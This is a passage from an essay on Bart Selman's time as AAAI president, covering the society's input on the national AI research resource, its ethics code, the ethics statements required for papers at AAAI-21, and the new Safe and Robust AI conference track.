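The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, ordered a task force to plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers shared access to computing and data. In July 2021 the government asked for public advice, and in September AAAI replied jointly with the CCC and the Computing Research Association's industry branch. *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (Bradley, Bliss and colleagues, 2021) lists Selman, then AAAI's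 president, among its eight authors, though how much of the text he wrote is unclear.

The roadmap's most distinctive argument was that researchers need more than computers and stored data. A fixed dataset is only a starting point for a system that learns by acting, because the system has to choose what to measure next, see the result and choose again. It can only do that in a real setting. The roadmap proposed an "AI-ready research hospital" where AI researchers from around the country could work with clinicians, mostly at a distance, on systems that monitor patients and advise on treatment. It also suggested a shared laboratory for automated experiments on new materials and a facility for robots that help people in assisted living.

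Testing an unfinished system on patients is riskier than testing it on old records. Bradley and colleagues wanted privacy considered at every stage, from data collection to analysis, and warned that all data is sensitive because any dataset can reveal things about another. They wrote that systems in critical uses must act reliably and make their uncertainty clear. They also suggested a "sandbox", a closed environment where researchers could study how to attack AI algorithms under ethical and security restrictions.

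The response says almost nothing new about alignment. Its passage on human values says that AI systems should align with human norms and take account of risks, benefits, harms and costs, and that this will require complex ethical and commonsense reasoning. That passage and the line on AI safety engineering are nearly identical to text in the roadmap. The response openly draws on the roadmap, but two years had passed, and it reflects little of what Selman had said about misalignment when he talked at length with the Future of Life Institute in May of that year.

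The authors also raised a serious difficulty for their own proposal. Citing an industry roundtable, they wrote that government-funded facilities could not match the capabilities of commercial clouds, and that the government should consider other strategies to avoid wasting money. Elsewhere they asked for regular public investment in hardware. These positions are compatible if the government rents most of its computing from companies and spends its own money on what companies do not sell, such as access to a working hospital. But renting leaves universities dependent on the firms whose dominance was a large part of the case for public infrastructure. The authors recognized some of this danger and recommended using several clouds to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

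### What followed

The clearest evidence that the roadmap had an effect concerns NSF's AI research institutes, which resemble the national centers it proposed. According to Douglas, writing on the CCC's own blog, NSF cited the roadmap in its 2019 call for proposals. The citation shows that NSF's staff knew of the roadmap but doesn't prove that it led to the programme. NSF issued the call within five months of the final text, so it had probably started planning before the roadmap was finished.

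The evidence that the roadmap influenced NAIRR is weaker. The roadmap came before the 2020 act, but that doesn't show that it led to the act, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI was also campaigning for a national research cloud. The 2021 response was a direct attempt to bring the roadmap's ideas into NAIRR, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had co-led the workshop on self-aware learning, sat on the task force. Neither fact establishes that the roadmap changed the plan.

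In its final report in January 2023, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. NSF first launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024, which it planned to run for two years (Axios, 2024). By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects with help from more than 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF. The 2026 spending package included $30 million for the pilot (Tech Policy Press, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is about 7 per cent of the yearly average the task force had requested, although companies and other agencies also contribute resources.

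NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. In September 2026 it announced a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The center will connect existing computers, data and AI models through one portal, train users and take over suitable parts of the pilot. A month earlier, NSF started a separate $100 million programme of regional AI infrastructure, initially with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

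This arrangement resembles one recommendation in the 2021 response, for a network of public and private sites under a single virtual organisation. NAIRR's stated goals also include advancing AI interpretability, security and trust, so some of its computing may support safety research. But the operations center's tasks are computing, data, software and training, and they include nothing like the AI-ready hospital.

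Congress has also not passed a law establishing NAIRR. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024, and approved a new version by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that vote as the latest action in early September. A Senate version went to committee in April, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Unless Congress passes one of them, NAIRR will depend on NSF's priorities and yearly budgets, without the decade-long commitments that Selman and his colleagues asked for in 2019 and 2021.

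## What did AAAI do about AI risk and ethics while Selman was president?

Selman succeeded Yolanda Gil as president in the summer of 2020, probably in July. That February, as president-elect, he had helped her present the society's awards in New York (AAAI, 2020). Francesca Rossi succeeded him in July 2022, and he became past president (AAAI, 2022). Both annual conferences of his term, AAAI-21 and AAAI-22, took place online during the pandemic.

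An AAAI president is the society's principal executive officer but shares control with others. Members elect four councilors a year to the Executive Council for three-year terms, volunteer chairs run the annual conference, and the past president presides over several awards committees. AAAI's measures between 2020 and 2022 were therefore not necessarily Selman's ideas, and its published news often doesn't show whose they were. The winter 2020 issue, for example, has conference plans, a prize and a call for council candidates, but no council minutes.

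Most of the society's work on ethics was under way before he took office:

| Measure | When it began | During Selman's term |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | 2018 | One edition, in May 2021 |
| Code of professional ethics | January 2019 | No known change |
| Social-impact track | By February 2020 | Ran in 2021 and 2022 |
| $1 million prize | Nominations opened in spring 2020 | First two awards |
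| Ethics statements in papers | Submissions for AAAI-21, due in September 2020 | New |
| Safe and Robust AI track | AAAI-23, which opened to authors on 4 July 2022 | Probably planned in his last months |

### What he inherited

The Executive Council adopted AAAI's code of professional ethics on 28 January 2019, when Gil was president. The code is adapted from that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a larger society for computer scientists, and much of it covers honesty, privacy, discrimination and competent work. Members who break it can be suspended or expelled.

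Under one clause of the code that is directly about risk, AI professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it as it changes in use, or not deploy it at all. Taken literally, this is a demanding rule. Selman told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that the hardest thing at that point in AI's history was to predict what AI could and could not do. On that view, the clause would apply to many systems. The code does not specifically address superhuman AI, loss of control or human extinction.

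Under Selman, AAAI continued the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which began before his presidency and brings computer scientists together with philosophers, lawyers, economists and other scholars. AIES's *Fourth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* lists earlier editions in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The fourth met online on 19–21 May 2021, and FLI published its interview with Selman on the second day. The fifth took place on 1–3 August 2022, just after he left office, but AIES's *Call for Papers* set the submission deadline for March, while he was still president.

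The social-impact track at the main conference also predates his presidency. In February 2020, AAAI gave an award to a paper from this track on an early-warning system for earthquakes. Reviewers in the track give weight to the social problem and to how well the method fits it, while the main track might simply reward technical novelty. This helps researchers whose work is useful but not very new to other computer scientists. Such work differs from research on AI risk, because a paper can show that AI detects earthquakes without addressing how an AI system might cause harm.

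Squirrel AI, an online education company, paid for the $1 million AAAI Squirrel AI Award for Artificial Intelligence for the Benefit of Humanity. AAAI wanted to reward work with long-lasting benefits to human life, and nominees did not need technical knowledge of AI. The first winner was Regina Barzilay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for machine-learning models that help to develop drugs and detect breast cancer early (AAAI, 2020).

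The second winner, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, works on interpretable machine learning, which means models whose reasoning people can follow. In the abstract of her prize lecture, scheduled for February 2022, she warned that "black box" models had already had serious consequences in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. Her work was closer to Selman's own concerns, as he had said the year before that value alignment felt "so closely related to interpretability". But there is no sign that he picked her. If one of the past president's committees chose her, Gil would have presided over it.

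AAAI also gave some attention to ethics in its magazine and at its smaller meetings. *AI Magazine* devoted its winter 2020 issue to AI for social impact and its spring 2021 issue to social disruption, according to *Rethinking AI Magazine Again* (2023). But most issues since winter 2017 had already carried at least one article on AI and society.

In March 2021, one of AAAI's ten spring symposia was about putting AI ethics into practice. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021), participants discussed why organisations that agree on ethical guidelines often fail to apply them at every level or when buying AI systems from others. They also noted that companies need guidelines that work globally, but no global authority exists to enforce them. These were sensible questions about the AI of 2021 rather than the intelligence explosion.

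### The ethics statements

The clearest new measure of Selman's term was an ethics policy for papers submitted to AAAI-21. Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia (UBC), one of the conference's two program chairs, introduced the policy and explained it in UBC Computer Science's *AI expert examines value of ethical statements* (2021). The conference asked every author to write about the possible ethical impact of their work, including its good and bad effects on society. Reviewers also had to consider these effects, and the chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

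The conference received about 10,000 submissions and published around 1,700. Reviewers flagged a very small fraction for ethical concerns. When a reviewer flagged a paper, senior members of the program committee looked at it first, then the chairs if necessary. In exceptional cases, the chairs asked AAAI's Ethics Committee for its opinion.

Leyton-Brown described one paper that would have been a clear accept if not for ethical concerns. The researchers had built an AI system using sensitive images of people. The people had given some consent, and the researchers were willing to make some of the changes the chairs wanted. The chairs still rejected the paper because no institutional review board had approved the work before the researchers collected the data. There were also doubts about whether the people knew enough about how their images would be used.

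So the policy had some force. But the problem in that paper was consent, a long-standing question in research on human subjects, so we can infer little from it about whether the reviewers could spot a paper whose results might be dangerous later.

Leyton-Brown was sceptical that anyone could do that reliably. Most AI papers make small mathematical improvements to existing techniques, and he compared the researchers who write them to someone who changed a programming language in 1953 and could not have foreseen the gig economy. The comparison is fair for a lot of theory but less convincing for applied work, since someone who improves a system for recognising faces in a crowd can make a decent guess at who will want it.

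He also thought much of the benefit came before review, when authors stopped to think and then changed or withdrew their papers. If so, counting rejections would understate the effect, but he gave no figures for how often authors did this. He worried that the statements might become "a superfluous, virtue-signaling exercise".

There is no evidence that Selman initiated the policy. Leyton-Brown said it was time to "align with the movement", since much of the field was already heading that way. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had required impact statements in 2020. The following year it replaced the separate section with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society (Ashurst, Hine and Sedille, 2021). The timing also makes Selman an unlikely source. Abstracts for AAAI-21 were due on 1 September 2020, about two months after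 he became president, so the chairs had probably started on the rules before his term began.

### What Selman said AAAI was doing

When Lucas Perry asked about his plans as president in the FLI interview, Selman said AAAI had "definitely stepped up" its contact with policymakers in Washington. The main aims were the shared national infrastructure from the 2019 roadmap and more research funding. He was pleased that planned government spending covered safety and fairness, a change he said had happened in the previous five years. The joint response on the national research resource followed in September.

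He also wanted fairness and value alignment to be a normal part of research proposals. Researchers would consider whether their project was relevant to these problems and, if so, what they could contribute. This is a good idea, because a funder can still change a project at the proposal stage, whereas a conference reviewer sees it when the work is finished. But AAAI could only press funders such as the National Science Foundation, who would make the decision, to adopt it. Selman gave no details of how a funder would judge the answers.

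Perry asked whether he had policy recommendations for existing AI systems. Selman had none for particular systems. He said AAAI encouraged companies to discuss bias, fairness and safety and to make their engineers aware of them. When Perry pressed him on the problems that industry has no incentive to solve, he was more specific:

- Social networks may need regulation, because spreading fake news can be profitable.
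- Makers of self-driving cars have a strong interest of their own in safety, so self-regulation may do much of the work.
- Financial firms keep their systems secret to stay ahead of competitors, and may create risks that nobody outside knows about. He had no good solution for this.

The third is the most interesting because it is an argument for letting outsiders inspect private systems. AAAI's main request in Washington was for shared computing and data, which would not have given anyone access to a trading firm's software.

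Selman also told Perry that AAAI now asked for "sort of an impact statement" with submissions. AAAI-21 did ask for one, but it is less clear how strict the rule was. According to UBC, the conference asked every author. The call for papers, as reproduced in Confident Conference's *AAAI 2021*, allowed two extra pages for references and "an ethics statement if applicable". Selman's description was closer to the call, as he spoke of research that "touches on something like value alignment or AI safety". Perhaps the chairs expected everyone to consider the ethics of their work but only some to write a statement.

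It is also unclear whether AAAI-22 kept the policy. By AAAI-23 it had at least become less prominent. In the overview of that conference's call for papers, AAAI required all authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and allowed only references on the extra pages, but did not mention an ethics statement. Reviewers were still supposed to consider responsible research practices, such as the treatment of human subjects, sensitive data and bias. These are easier to check than a paper's long-term effects, and they cover the problem that got the paper rejected in 2021.

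### Existential-risk papers and the safety track

Perry then asked whether catastrophic or existential risk from AI had a place at AAAI. Selman said the subject fitted the society's mission and that the conference had room for a serious paper on it, possibly a position paper, though he had not personally seen one there. He said that as president he "would definitely encourage us to branch out".

Selman hadn't seen such a paper, but that is weak evidence that nobody had submitted one, since no president reads 10,000 submissions. Still, the arrangements for AAAI-21 suggest that the subject was marginal. The organisers chose three focus areas: combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, responding to COVID-19, and using AI to run conferences. Their list of topics included the philosophy and ethics of AI but had no separate entry for safety. Safety researchers did have a workshop, SafeAI,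 which had met alongside the conference since 2019.

AAAI-22 was the last annual conference of Selman's presidency and the only one after the interview. It had a main track, the social-impact track and a "Blue Sky" track in which senior members presented new ideas. AAAI's online programme lists no track for safety. The Blue Sky track would have suited the kind of position paper Selman had in mind. It already included work on ethical questions, and AAAI lists one paper on consent as a foundation for responsible autonomy and another on how algorithms allocate scarce resources. But Selman's remark does not seem to have led to a special call for papers on existential risk.

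A year later, for AAAI-23, the organisers introduced a special track on Safe and Robust AI. They wanted research on systems that can withstand disturbances, failures and new circumstances, and that offer some assurance of avoiding "unsafe, irrecoverable situations". Selman's Sokoban network, which had a blind spot for corners, offered no such assurance. Reviewers judged papers by how well their methods fitted the needs of safety and robustness. Safety researchers now had criteria suited to their work, as applied researchers already did in the social-impact track.

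It is hard to say who deserves credit for the track. The site opened to authors on 4 July 2022, the month of the handover, so the organisers must have done much of the planning while Selman was president. Brian Williams of MIT was the general chair, and the program chairs were Jennifer Neville and Yiling Chen, who was also on the Executive Council until that July. In its call, AAAI presented the track as a response to the spread of AI through society. The call does not mention Selman, value alignment or existential risk, although research on keeping a system out of irrecoverable situations could be relevant to the last two. AAAI kept the track for its 2024 conference under the name Safe, Robust and Responsible AI.

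### No second panel

Selman does not seem to have commissioned a successor to the 2008–09 panel. AAAI's website lists only two presidential panels, that one and a 2025 panel on the future of AI research. The site is not a complete archive, since its section on past policy reports has two documents from the 1990s but omits the 2019 roadmap. But a presidential panel is public and has a couple of dozen prominent members, so it would be odd for AAAI to list the panels before and after his term and omit one in between.

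Selman had a good reason to hold another panel, since he told Perry that questions which used to be academic were "now very real". A new panel could have asked whether AAAI's researchers still thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, and this time published their reasons. But AI100 was already producing regular studies, and Selman had only recently finished the roadmap, so there were also reasons not to hold one. Selman did not explain in the interview why there was no new panel, and Perry did not ask.
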